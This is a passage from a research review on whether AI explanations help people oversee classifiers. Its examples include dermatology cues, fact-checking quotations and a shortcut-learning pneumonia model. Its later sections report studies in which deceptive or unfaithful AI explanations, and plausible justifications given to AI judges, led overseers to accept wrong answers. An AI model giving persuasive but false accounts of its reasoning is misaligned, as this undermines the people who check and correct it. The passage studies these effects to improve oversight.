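More experienced clinicians should be better at checking features, but the evidence is inconsistent. In the 2024 study, people with more experience of dermoscopy benefited slightly more from the features, and those who rarely used dermoscopy did worse with the features than with the diagnosis alone. The 2025 study, which measured experience in years, found no such relationship. HospiMedica International's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that expertise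 also changed the benefits and risks of explanations in a dermatology study led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but that study compared heatmaps, similar images and plain-language explanations.

### Which prediction was right?

The first prediction from the psychology of expert recognition was that named cues would raise sensitivity (*d′*). The second was that they would make people more willing to accept any advice (a higher *c*) and might also lower sensitivity. None of these papers reports *d′* or *c*, but their figures allow rough estimates.

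| | *d′* without cues | *d′* with cues | *c* without cues | *c* with cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, fixed cues | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Birds, fixed cues | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Birds, changeable cues | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Moles, 2024 study | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

"Without cues" here means people saw only the system's verdict. The estimates combine everyone's decisions, and those for the 2024 study assume the classifier misclassified 19% of the images, as it did on its test set. Each group in the email and bird experiments made fewer than 200 decisions about wrong advice, so a difference of less than about 0.3 in *d′* could easily be due to chance.

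The email result supports the first prediction. People with fixed cues were more sensitive to errors and also slightly more willing to overrule the model. The result for changeable bird cues is in the same direction but is too uncertain to add much support.

The 2024 melanoma study fits the milder version of the second prediction. The clinicians became slightly more likely to accept the system's advice, whether it was right or wrong, and no better at telling good advice from bad. The smaller group in the 2025 study seems to have shifted in the same direction, but their greater acceptance improved accuracy because the system was usually right.

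Cues helped members of the public more than dermatologists, even though dermatologists were much better equipped to check them. This may be because the public had more to learn. Someone who has never thought about how to recognise a fraudulent email learns something from a list of warning signs, while a dermatologist already knows that grey patterns suggest melanoma, so the list may mostly reassure them. But the experiments differed in too many other ways to test this explanation.

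The eye-tracking data give little support to the stronger version of the second prediction, that people would recognise a familiar pattern and stop looking. When the dermatologists agreed with the system, their eyes stopped at an average of 14.2 points without features and 16.7 with them. When they disagreed, the figures were 19.6 and 22.7. They evidently did not look less when they saw features, but they also had more on the screen to look at. These counts do not show whether they examined the rest of the mole more carefully.

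Cues should help most with errors that come from misreported cues. The bird experiment is the only one of the four in which the cause of the errors is reasonably clear. The errors came from badly detected cues, but fixed cues did not help people catch them. For the melanoma studies, Chanda and colleagues do not say how many of the wrong diagnoses came with false features and how many came with accurate but incomplete ones. If clinicians accepted more wrong diagnoses because they saw features, they may have missed features that were not on the list or believed features that were not on the mole.

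## Do other explanations, or the evidence alone, work better?

Named cues did little to help the dermatologists catch errors, but the alternatives may be no better. Developers more often explain decisions with heatmaps, lists of influential features or similar past cases. Some researchers have also shown people only the evidence the system found, without its verdict or reasons.

### The average effect of explanations

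In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined 33 experiments from 27 articles. Each experiment measured how often people classified something correctly. Haag expressed each effect in standard deviations, dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the typical spread among individuals.

Most of the benefit of AI advice with explanations comes from the advice. People who received both did better than people without AI by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who received the same kind of advice without explanations by only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, these differences would be about eight points and a little over one point.

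Even the estimate of 0.09 may be too high. The effect was 0.28 in experiments with a high risk of bias, for example from unclear randomisation, but only 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it could easily be due to chance. When Haag left out the high-risk experiments, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

The type of explanation made no measurable difference. The effect was 0.11 for explanations that show how much each feature mattered, 0.07 for similar or typical examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe what would have to change for the system to give another answer. Haag did not examine named cues as a separate type and left out experiments in which the same people worked with several kinds of support, as the dermatologists did.

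Because Haag analysed only overall accuracy, the results don't show whether explanations helped people catch errors. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and its explanations raise people's accuracy by five percentage points when the system is right but lower it by 15 points when the system is wrong. Average accuracy would rise by one point, close to the pooled result, even though people had become much worse at catching errors.

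### Explanations attached to wrong advice

Personnel selection provides a more direct test. Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, asked students to act as recruiters and judge 16 CVs against a list of criteria. The three experiments on explanations had 791 participants in total. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with an explanation. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

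People working alone judged 71% to 73% of the CVs correctly, but people given wrong advice judged only 61% to 63% correctly. In the first two experiments, the explanation was a heatmap that coloured the words most important to the AI. When the advice was wrong, people with heatmaps did slightly better than people without them under a limit of 60 seconds per CV, and slightly worse with no time limit, but neither difference was statistically significant.

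The third experiment used charts that were closer to named cues, but they did not measurably help people reject wrong advice. Each selection criterion had a bar showing how far the applicant met it, green if fully and red if not. Cecil and colleagues had expected the charts to expose mistakes. If every bar was green but the verdict was "unsuitable", for instance, the advice was probably wrong. People could also compare each bar with the CV.

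The charts made people more confident in their decisions when the advice was wrong, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, but made almost no difference when it was right. Some of these people had correctly rejected the wrong advice, so their confidence was not always misplaced, but the charts had not made the group more accurate.

These participants were students, although many had some experience in human resources. In an earlier experiment without explanations, wrong advice misled human resources employees about as often as students, so experience alone may not protect people much.

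Explanations also made little difference to doctors' prescriptions. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors chose without it. When doctors also saw which patient features had most influenced the suggestion, the shift was 85 millilitres an hour. For the blood pressure drug, the two shifts were the same.

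Experts don't agree on the right doses for such patients, so this experiment can't show whether the doctors resisted bad advice. It does show that asking doctors about an explanation is a poor way to evaluate it, since those who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained suggestions any more closely. Several also commented that the listed features made little physiological sense, so the explanations were poorly aligned with their expertise. Nagendran and colleagues mention an earlier study of psychiatric medication that did include deliberately bad recommendations, and explanations did not protect clinicians from them.

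In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues propose a reason why explanations might even do harm. They had 200 people judge whether 12 used cars were worth more than $15,000, with advice from an AI that was wrong half the time. About half of the participants also saw how much different features of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers counted how often people switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one, and from a wrong answer to its correct one.

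People who found the AI more transparent switched more often, both to right answers and to wrong ones. They also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes went with more switches to wrong answers. After the researchers accounted for these attitudes, transparency was associated with fewer switches to wrong answers. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations help people to scrutinise advice but also encourage them to trust the AI and leave the responsibility to it.

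This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the researchers randomly assigned the explanations, not how transparent people found the AI. Someone who already trusts an AI may describe it as transparent for that reason. The randomised comparison found much weaker relationships. Seeing explanations had a correlation of only 0.105 with harmful switches and 0.039 with helpful ones, and with 200 people, both could easily be due to chance.

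### Showing only the evidence

In all these experiments, the explanation came with a verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested what happens without a verdict. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI assistant had already divided each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict.

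The assistant judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, while individuals working alone judged 75.1% correctly. But its confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, and people did better than it did on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. The researchers therefore focused on these sentences and compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance, using a separate group of about 72 people for each.

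The table shows the main results. "No clear change" means no statistically significant difference from people working alone.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning | Higher | No clear change |
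| Verdict alone | Higher | No clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Lower |
| The same, with the AI's confidence | 84% | Lower |
| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

The fullest displays helped most when the AI was right but did harm when it was wrong. Selected quotations helped less when the AI was right, but did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Of the nine forms of assistance, only the quotations significantly improved accuracy over all 280 sentences, to 73.3%.

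The people who saw quotations didn't know the AI's verdict, so they couldn't accept or reject it. But comparing their answers with that verdict still gives an estimate of how well they separated the AI's errors from its correct verdicts. That estimate, *d′*, was about 0.9 without assistance and 1.2 with quotations. About four-fifths of the improvement came from sentences the AI had judged correctly.

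An AI can find useful evidence even when its verdict is wrong. For example, it may find the right passage but misread it, and someone who sees only the passage can read it correctly. Jain and colleagues suggest this may be why the quotations did no harm. They classified cases by whether the AI's final verdict was wrong, not by whether its evidence was.

The quotations were the best of nine forms of assistance, and their overall advantage (p = 0.023) would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons. The finding that they did no harm is also uncertain, because each group gave only about 470 ratings of sentences that the AI had got wrong. The true effect of quotations on these sentences could be a loss of around four percentage points.

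The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round with people from the same pool, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the low-confidence sentences, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and people were significantly less accurate with a display of reasoning, verdicts and confidence than with no assistance. The quotations may have saved beginners from a search that practised people could do well themselves. If so, experts may gain little from evidence they would have found anyway.

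### Two later experiments

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks, including science questions, long texts and detecting deception. People saw the two answers that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, rated most likely, each with a short explanation. The study did not test evidence alone.

On 122 items where the model had low confidence, this raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model's answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, although the smaller gain could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overreliance. But Jain and colleagues found the same pattern with quotations, a clear gain when the AI is right and no clear change when it is wrong, and described it as ideal. Neither result shows that people became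 better or worse at catching errors.

There was other evidence that the suggestions could mislead. People tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. On tedious tasks, some used a suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept the evidence constant and varied the explanation. They gave 208 people eight claims to check, along with an AI's verdict, its certainty and two documents they could click to open. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, and another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty. Participants could use the verdict or ask for more research.

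| Explanation | Used the verdict when right | Used the verdict when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Reasons for uncertainty | 71% | 32% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. If asking for more research counts as flagging the verdict, *d′* was about 1.0 in all three groups. But the explanations did change how people worked. All the documents were opened by 83% of the people without an explanation, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. The people with an explanation apparently used it in place of some of the reading.

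Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence prevented the overreliance that explanations can cause. Their experiment can't confirm this because every group had the evidence, but it does show that explanations added little when people could easily read the sources. This finding is relevant to dermatology, where the image containing the evidence is always on the screen.

### The cost of checking

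Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld have proposed that an explanation helps when it makes the answer easier to check, which would account for many of these results. By this standard, an explanation could describe a system's reasoning perfectly and still be useless to an overseer if checking the answer takes as long as before.

The argument fits with the idea that people choose how carefully to check. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that people weigh the effort of studying an explanation against deferring to the AI. Suppose that one answer in five is wrong, that a missed error causes ten minutes of extra work, and that checking always reveals the error. Checking then saves two minutes on average, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less than two minutes.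 An explanation that cuts checking time from five minutes to one would make checking worthwhile, but a cut from five to three would not be enough.

A quotation can make checking much easier. If a sentence gives the year a bridge opened, one line from a reliable source may settle whether it is right. A list of search results leaves most of the checking to the reader, which may be why search results alone didn't help. Xu and colleagues also found that suggestions helped most when they made verification easier, for instance by narrowing a long text to one specific possibility.

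The personnel experiments are harder to reconcile with the argument. The bars should have made it easier to check a CV against the criteria, but people did not reject more wrong advice. Removing the time limit in the heatmap experiment didn't help either. Making the check easier may be necessary, but people still have to do it and notice when the advice is wrong.

Checking a reason is also different from checking an answer. A dermatologist can quickly see whether a mole has an irregular pigment network, but some harmless moles have one too, so this doesn't settle whether the mole is melanoma. The definitive check is to remove the mole and examine the tissue. Named cues therefore make the reasons easy to check, but the diagnosis may remain almost as hard to check as before, so success with quotations in fact-checking may not carry over to diagnosis.

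### Why examples and feature lists differ

Chen and colleagues found that examples worked better than a short list of features, even though examples take longer to read. This suggests that the effort of checking isn't all that matters. They asked 26 people, many of them researchers or engineers, to think aloud while working with an AI. Half of the participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from a biography.

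Each participant judged 16 cases alone and then judged them again with the AI's prediction. For eight cases, they also saw weights showing how much each feature or word had influenced that prediction. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar cases from the training data, with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each. Feature weights did not improve accuracy over working alone, and they increased overreliance. Examples reduced overreliance, and with them people did better than either people or the AI alone.

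The experiment was small. Each participant saw only three wrong predictions with each type of explanation, which makes 78 decisions per type. Other studies disagree about which type is better, and Haag found no reliable difference. Its main value lies in the participants' comments, which suggest three ways in which people come to overrule an AI:

- **Intuition about the outcome.** They already have a strong view of the right answer. One participant knew that truck drivers can earn a lot and ignored a prediction that contradicted this.
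- **Intuition about the features.** They see that the AI has given a feature too much weight, or has overlooked something.
- **Intuition about the AI's limits.** They recognise a kind of case that the AI is likely to get wrong.

Feature weights interfered with the first of these. In the biographies, the highlighting was on the text itself and directed people's reading. One participant said it made them "think less". Examples appeared beside the case, so people could form their own view first and consult the examples only if they needed them.

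The two types also provide different information. A feature list describes how the AI decides, but the overseer has to supply the knowledge of how the case *should* be decided. People who lacked that knowledge often found nothing to object to and deferred to the AI. Examples with correct answers add facts about the task. They can also expose the AI's limits by showing that it got a similar case wrong or that even the most similar cases are not very similar. Copying the examples' correct answers would have given the right prediction only 60% to 63% of the time, so people had to reason about how the cases differed.

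People also used explanations to justify the AI's answer. One participant saw the AI predict "professor" alongside highlighted medical words, decided the person could be a professor of medicine, and accepted the prediction. The naval officers who fitted conflicting data into their first idea of an aircraft did something similar.

Expert cues share some of the weaknesses of feature lists, because they also direct attention and describe the system's side of the decision. But experts have knowledge that many of these participants lacked. A dermatologist knows what an irregular network suggests and can see whether a mole has one. This should make the second route to overruling an AI much easier, although dermatologists often disagree about which features matter in a particular mole.

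### Do named cues work as reasons or as pointers?

An outlined patch labelled "grey patterns" explains the decision by showing the dermatologist that the system relied on grey patterns. It also directs the dermatologist to a part of the mole that deserves a closer look.

Existing experiments can't separate the effect of pointing people to evidence from the effect of explaining the AI's reasoning, but there are hints that pointing matters more. In the 2025 melanoma study, the system didn't calculate its diagnosis from the displayed feature, so any information the feature provided was about the mole, not about how the system reached its diagnosis. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, quotations alone improved overall accuracy, while quotations with the AI's reasoning did not improve it significantly. However, the difference between the two displays could be due to chance.

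A better test would give dermatologists the same images and the same outlined features, and change only what surrounds them:

| Group | AI's diagnosis | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | None |
| 2 | Yes | None |
| 3 | Yes | Described as the reasons for the diagnosis |
| 4 | Yes | Described as features found in the image |
| 5 | No | Described as features found in the image |

If group 3 caught more errors than group 4, knowing the system's reasons would have helped. If groups 3 and 4 did equally well and both did better than group 2, the features would be helping by pointing people to the evidence. Comparing groups 4 and 5 would show whether the diagnosis distracts people from evidence they could have judged well without it, as the AI's verdict seems to have done in fact-checking.

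Everyone would need to read the same definitions of the features beforehand, because learning what to look for can help by itself. The researchers would also need enough wrong diagnoses to analyse separately, including some with falsely reported features and some whose reported features were accurate but incomplete. For group 5, they could score each answer by whether it agreed with the hidden diagnosis, as in the estimate for quotations.

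Hiding the diagnosis may be difficult, because a dermatologist who sees three melanoma features outlined can guess what the system concluded. The display for group 5 would therefore also have to include features that suggest a harmless mole, and groups 3 and 4 would need the same features to keep the comparison fair.

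## What happens to oversight when an explanation misstates the system's basis?

Pointing a dermatologist to a real feature of a mole can help even if the system ignored that feature. But a dermatologist who takes the feature for the system's reason now believes something false about the system. This is one of three faults that advice with an explanation can have:

- **The advice is wrong.** The system outputs "melanoma", but the mole is harmless.
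- **The explanation is false about the world.** It cites an irregular pigment network, but the network is regular.
- **The explanation is false about the system.** It cites an irregular network, and the mole has one, but the output depended on something else.

Each fault can occur without the others, and looking at the mole reliably exposes only a false statement about the mole.

Researchers often call an explanation "incorrect" without saying whether it misdescribes the world or the system. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), explanations raised trust in some experiments even when they were incorrect, while in others nonsensical or inaccurate ones could lower it. The results may differ partly because the experiments tested different kinds of errors.

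### Experts trust familiar reasons

Han and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of an explanation that is false about the system. They asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to imagine advising an organisation on which image classifiers to adopt. The three tasks were telling male from female monarch butterflies, telling monarchs from a similar species, and telling two lung conditions apart on chest X-rays. The researchers taught both groups to tell the species apart, but taught only the students to sex the butterflies, which made the students the experts on that task. They taught nobody about X-rays, so the doctors were the experts there.

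Participants classified four images in each task and then saw an explanation of a model's prediction for each one. Each explanation highlighted either a region an expert would look at or an irrelevant one. It also had a faithfulness score between 0 and 1, which measured how well the explanation reproduced the model's output on slightly altered versions of the image. The score was either very low, such as 0.05, or very high, such as 0.95. Participants then rated the model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The models were invented, and the researchers described all of them as 97% accurate.

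The table shows how much each change raised the average rating in the two tasks that included both experts and lay people. Asterisks mark differences the paper reports as statistically significant.

| Change | Doctors, X-rays (experts) | Students, butterfly sexes (experts) | Students, X-rays (lay) | Doctors, butterfly sexes (lay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant to relevant region, high score | 1.81* | 1.50* | 0.23 | −0.10 |
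| Irrelevant to relevant region, low score | 1.11* | 1.05* | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Low to high score, relevant region | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Low to high score, irrelevant region | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.80* |

The second row is the most worrying. A score of 0.05 means the highlighted region reveals almost nothing about how the model works, so it shouldn't matter whether the region is correct. The doctors still rated the model 1.11 points higher when the region was correct. One doctor reported checking "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy", which an unfaithful explanation cannot show.

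Students who had only just learned to tell male butterflies from female ones behaved much like the doctors, so this habit doesn't take years of practice. People may only need some knowledge of their own to compare the explanation with.

Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on alignment and lay people on faithfulness. The evidence is stronger for the claim about experts. Among lay people, only one of the four comparisons involving the score was significant, and the students hardly reacted to anything about the X-rays. The doctors may not have ignored the score entirely. When the highlighted region was relevant, a high score raised their rating by 0.82 points, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.0026).

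The paper gives its significance threshold as 0.0001, calculated by dividing 0.05 by 36 tests. That division actually gives about 0.0014, which fits the paper's asterisks, so the printed figure is probably a slip. The difference matters because the doctors' 1.11-point difference (p = 0.000245) would miss the printed threshold.

The groups were also small, and the researchers had devised the faithfulness score themselves, so some doctors may have disregarded it because they didn't understand it. Participants were deciding whether to recommend a model, not whether a particular output was wrong, so the experiment can't show whether unfaithful explanations make people miss errors. But in practice an overseer rarely gets a faithfulness score, and so has little except alignment to judge an explanation by.

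Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) found the same weakness in another field, law and criminal justice. Explanations built from acceptable features raised experts' trust in a model that used unacceptable ones. These explanations were aligned but unfaithful, so the experts' knowledge of which features a model ought to use could not help them detect the unacceptable ones. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as one of the few studies of incorrect explanations.

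### Explanations with no basis at all

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, tested explanations that had no connection to any model. They asked 80 people to guess whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. Participants then saw fake AI predictions, which were right only half the time, and could change their answers. Half of the participants also saw explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

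The explanations did not make people more likely to follow the AI. With or without explanations, people switched to the AI's answer in only about 8% of the cases where it differed from theirs. Seven people with explanations switched at least once, compared with ten without. Median trust was slightly higher with explanations (−0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2), but only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire.

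This is weak evidence that baseless explanations are harmless. So few people followed the AI that the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference. It also had no group that saw faithful explanations, so it couldn't show whether people can tell them from baseless ones. The participants' comments suggest they may not be able to. The researchers had told them that the AI knew only the artist, country and lyrics, yet some explanations praised the singer's delivery or the tempo. None of the 23 people who commented on the explanations pointed this out.

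People may miss such signs because they don't read explanations closely. In a later experiment, reported in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to predict which university students would drop out. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people shown that explanation did not follow the instruction. The researchers admit that they hid it too well. The AI had also agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, and across the experiment, people spent about 46% less time on their final decision when the AI agreed with them. A false account of the system may therefore get the least scrutiny when it supports what the overseer already believes.

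### Explanations that do not match the advice

Other experiments varied whether the explanation fitted the system's answer. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) and *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) both report on bird identification by 136 people, 83 of them experts and 53 non-experts. The average test scores, the pool of 66 images and the accuracy figures are also the same in both papers. They almost certainly analyse one experiment, so their agreement does not count as a replication.

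Each person identified 12 birds alone and then again with an AI's answer and explanation. The AI was right about six. Some people saw a written description of the bird, and others saw the three most similar photographs from the training data. The researchers called an explanation correct if it matched the species the AI named. Each person saw equal numbers of matching and mismatched explanations for right and wrong answers.

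When experts' first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the experts kept their answer 57% of the time if the photographs were mismatched, but only 29% of the time if the photographs matched. (One sentence in the 2023 paper states the opposite, but it contradicts the paper's own regression.) With written descriptions, experts kept their answer nine percentage points more often if the descriptions matched. Assertive wording, such as "definitely" instead of "might be", had no measurable effect.

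When the AI names the wrong species, three photographs of that species make the mistake look well supported, while photographs of another species can reveal it. In one case, the AI identified a Tennessee warbler as an orange-crowned warbler, but all three photographs showed Tennessee warblers. The researchers counted this explanation as incorrect although it pointed to the right answer, so it would be wrong to conclude from such cases that false explanations help experts.

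The explanation may even have been faithful. The researchers chose the photographs by comparing features that a neural network had extracted from each image. If the AI used the same features, the mismatch correctly showed that they were closer to those of another species than to those of the species the AI named.

The mismatched photographs also made both experts and non-experts less likely to follow correct advice. Non-experts who had started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one 26 percentage points less often when the photographs were mismatched. Mismatches made people more willing to overrule the AI in general, which does not show that they became better at recognising its errors. The mismatches could not help them do that, because they were equally common with right and wrong answers. Reacting to mismatches would improve error detection if they were more common when a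 system was wrong.

### False reasons for correct advice

A false explanation could also do harm that lasts after the advice is gone. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues had 160 people classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, first unaided, then with help, then unaided again. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the explanations and the advice, which was always right. The false explanations referred to things visible in the photograph but justified the answer with characteristics of the other styles. Afterwards, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored their descriptions.

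| Help | Accuracy with help | Accuracy afterwards | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and true explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and false explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The advice was always right, so every mistake in the last two groups' aided answers was a rejection of good advice. The rate of this underreliance was 7.5% with true explanations and 14% with false ones, a statistically significant difference. Some people apparently noticed that the reasons were wrong and mistakenly concluded that the answer was wrong too.

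The paper's abstract goes further and reports that false explanations impaired people's ability to do the task on their own, but the final test doesn't establish this. The gap of nine percentage points between people who had seen true explanations and those who had seen false ones could be due to chance (p = 0.085). People who had seen false explanations also did almost as well as those who had seen only advice, and they had improved by 11 points since the first test.

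There is slightly better evidence that false explanations damaged people's understanding. People who had seen them described the architectural styles less accurately than people who had seen only advice (p = 0.046), but not significantly less accurately than people who had seen true explanations. If this result holds up, false explanations could weaken oversight, because someone who has learned the wrong cues is less able to check the next explanation. A dermatologist, who already knows the signs of melanoma, should be much harder to mislead in this way than a novice looking at buildings.

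### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

Language models can write a fluent justification for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,192 people in which deceptive explanations were more persuasive than either honest explanations or deceptive labels without explanations.

An explanation that misstates the system's basis can weaken oversight even if the model isn't deceptive. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied people who could not check a model's answers. Showing them the model's written reasoning, or an explanation written after the answer, made them more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) likewise found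 that explanations increased reliance without meaningfully improving average accuracy. Fewer people outperformed the AI when its explanations were persuasive than when they were neutral or absent.

Plausible explanations can also mislead AI overseers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) had 14 models judge whether answers were correct. When a wrong answer came with an ordinary, plausible justification, the judges' rejection rate fell by an average of 12.7 percentage points. Deliberate attempts to persuade the judges had about the same effect, lowering the rate by 12.5 points. Two of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

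Explanations worked much better in one experiment. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When they saw a language model's answers with its explanations, they agreed with 89.2% of its right answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones. When they saw only the answers, the figures were 62.5% and 27.5%. The explanations therefore reduced both underreliance and overreliance, and they outperformed explanations written by experts.

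The difference may come from how easily people could check the answers, as Fok and Weld's account would predict. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, whereas Palod and colleagues deliberately gave people no way to check. Questioning the model seems to be a poor substitute for checking its answer, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no evidence that people who interacted with a language model were more accurate than the model alone.

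### Can an unfaithful reason still be useful?

The LSAT result supports one reply to the worry about unfaithful explanations, which is that an argument can be good regardless of what produced it. Perhaps, then, overseers should judge the reasons on their merits and ignore how the system works. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, recommend treating language models' explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, but also warn that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". Both positions are right, but they apply to different decisions.

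An unfaithful explanation can help an overseer decide whether to accept a particular answer by pointing to evidence they had overlooked. Similarly, readers in the LSAT experiment could benefit from a valid argument without knowing whether it had led the model to its answer.

Even then, a true reason may be weaker evidence than it seems, because the system may have chosen it to fit the verdict. Suppose there are ten signs of melanoma. Among the moles a system calls melanoma, each sign appears in 40% of the real melanomas and 15% of the harmless moles, independently of the others. If a dermatologist decides in advance to look for a particular sign and finds it, that evidence favours melanoma by a factor of 0.40 / 0.15, or about 2.7.

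Suppose the system reaches its verdict in some other way and then cites one of the ten signs, chosen at random from those the mole has. It will find at least one in 99% of melanomas, but also in 80% of harmless moles, so the cited sign favours melanoma by a factor of only 1.2. If 70% of the system's melanoma verdicts are right, the sign should raise the dermatologist's confidence to 74%, but someone who overlooked how the sign was chosen would raise it to 86%. The dermatologist can correct for this by looking for the other nine signs as well, but that uses up much of the time the explanation was supposed to save.

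Unfaithfulness also makes false reasons harder to interpret. If a faithful explanation cites a network that isn't there, the verdict rests on a mistake and deserves suspicion, but if the explanation is unfaithful, the verdict may have a good basis that the explanation doesn't mention. Rejecting the verdict because the stated reason is false can then mean rejecting correct advice, as people did with the advice about buildings.

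The reply fails when an overseer is deciding how far to trust the system next time. The overseer then needs to know which cases the system is likely to get wrong, and a true statement about one mole doesn't reveal this. Suppose a system's explanations have repeatedly cited the pigment network, so a dermatologist decides to overrule it whenever the network is too faint to judge. Of the next 100 moles, 20 have faint networks, and the system misdiagnoses 20 of the 100.

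| | The system relies on the network | The system relies on something unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses flagged, of 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Right diagnoses flagged, of 80 | 8 | 16 |
| Sensitivity *d′* | 1.5 | 0 |

In the first column, the explanations are faithful and the errors cluster where the pigment network is faint, so the rule the dermatologist learned from the explanations catches most of them. In the second column, the errors are unrelated to the network. The dermatologist flags just as many diagnoses but catches no more errors than someone who flags 20 at random, even though every explanation may have been true of the mole it described.

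Deciding whether to recommend a system, as Han and colleagues' participants did, is also a judgment about future cases, so faithfulness should count heavily.

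## Can expert cues expose a system that relies on something no expert would use?

A faithful explanation must name whatever the system relied on, and a list of expert cues may not include it. Radiologists judge a chest X-ray by cues such as cloudy patches, fluid and collapsed lung tissue. A list of those cues would leave out the hospital's label in the corner of the image and the make of the scanner. If a system relies on the label, an explanation limited to the list cannot describe its decision correctly.

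The label would be easy to add to the list if anyone thought of it. But a system may also pick up a statistical pattern, spread over thousands of pixels, that radiologists couldn't add because none of them has noticed it or has a word for it.

### A hospital label reported as an opacity

Suppose a developer trains a model to detect pneumonia using equal numbers of X-rays from two hospitals, each of which prints its own label on the image. At Hospital A, 60 out of every 100 patients have pneumonia, and at Hospital B, 10 out of 100 do. The model learns to output "pneumonia" whenever it finds A's label. It therefore classifies 60 out of 100 patients correctly at A and 90 out of 100 at B, or 75% overall, without using the lungs. Testing it on more X-rays from the same hospitals would give the same result, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever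 Hans* (2026) warns that such a model's performance can look good until it is used in a new setting.

The model also reports a finding, "opacity in the lower lobe", meaning a cloudy patch at the base of the lung. During training, the part of the model meant to detect this opacity learned to respond to A's label. A radiologist at Hospital A therefore sees 100 verdicts of "pneumonia", each with this opacity as the reason. Suppose the opacity is really there in 45 of the 60 patients with pneumonia, and in 15 of the 40 without pneumonia, who have it for some other reason. A radiologist who rejects the verdict whenever the opacity is missing will catch 25 of the 40 errors but also overrule 15 of the 60 correct verdicts.

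That is a *d′* of about 1, but it comes entirely from the radiologist's own look at the lungs, because the system gives the same verdict and reason for every patient. The result could be wrongly credited to the explanation. The radiologist will probably conclude that the system reports too many opacities, when it actually ignores the lungs. Nothing at Hospital A can correct that impression, because every X-ray there has the label.

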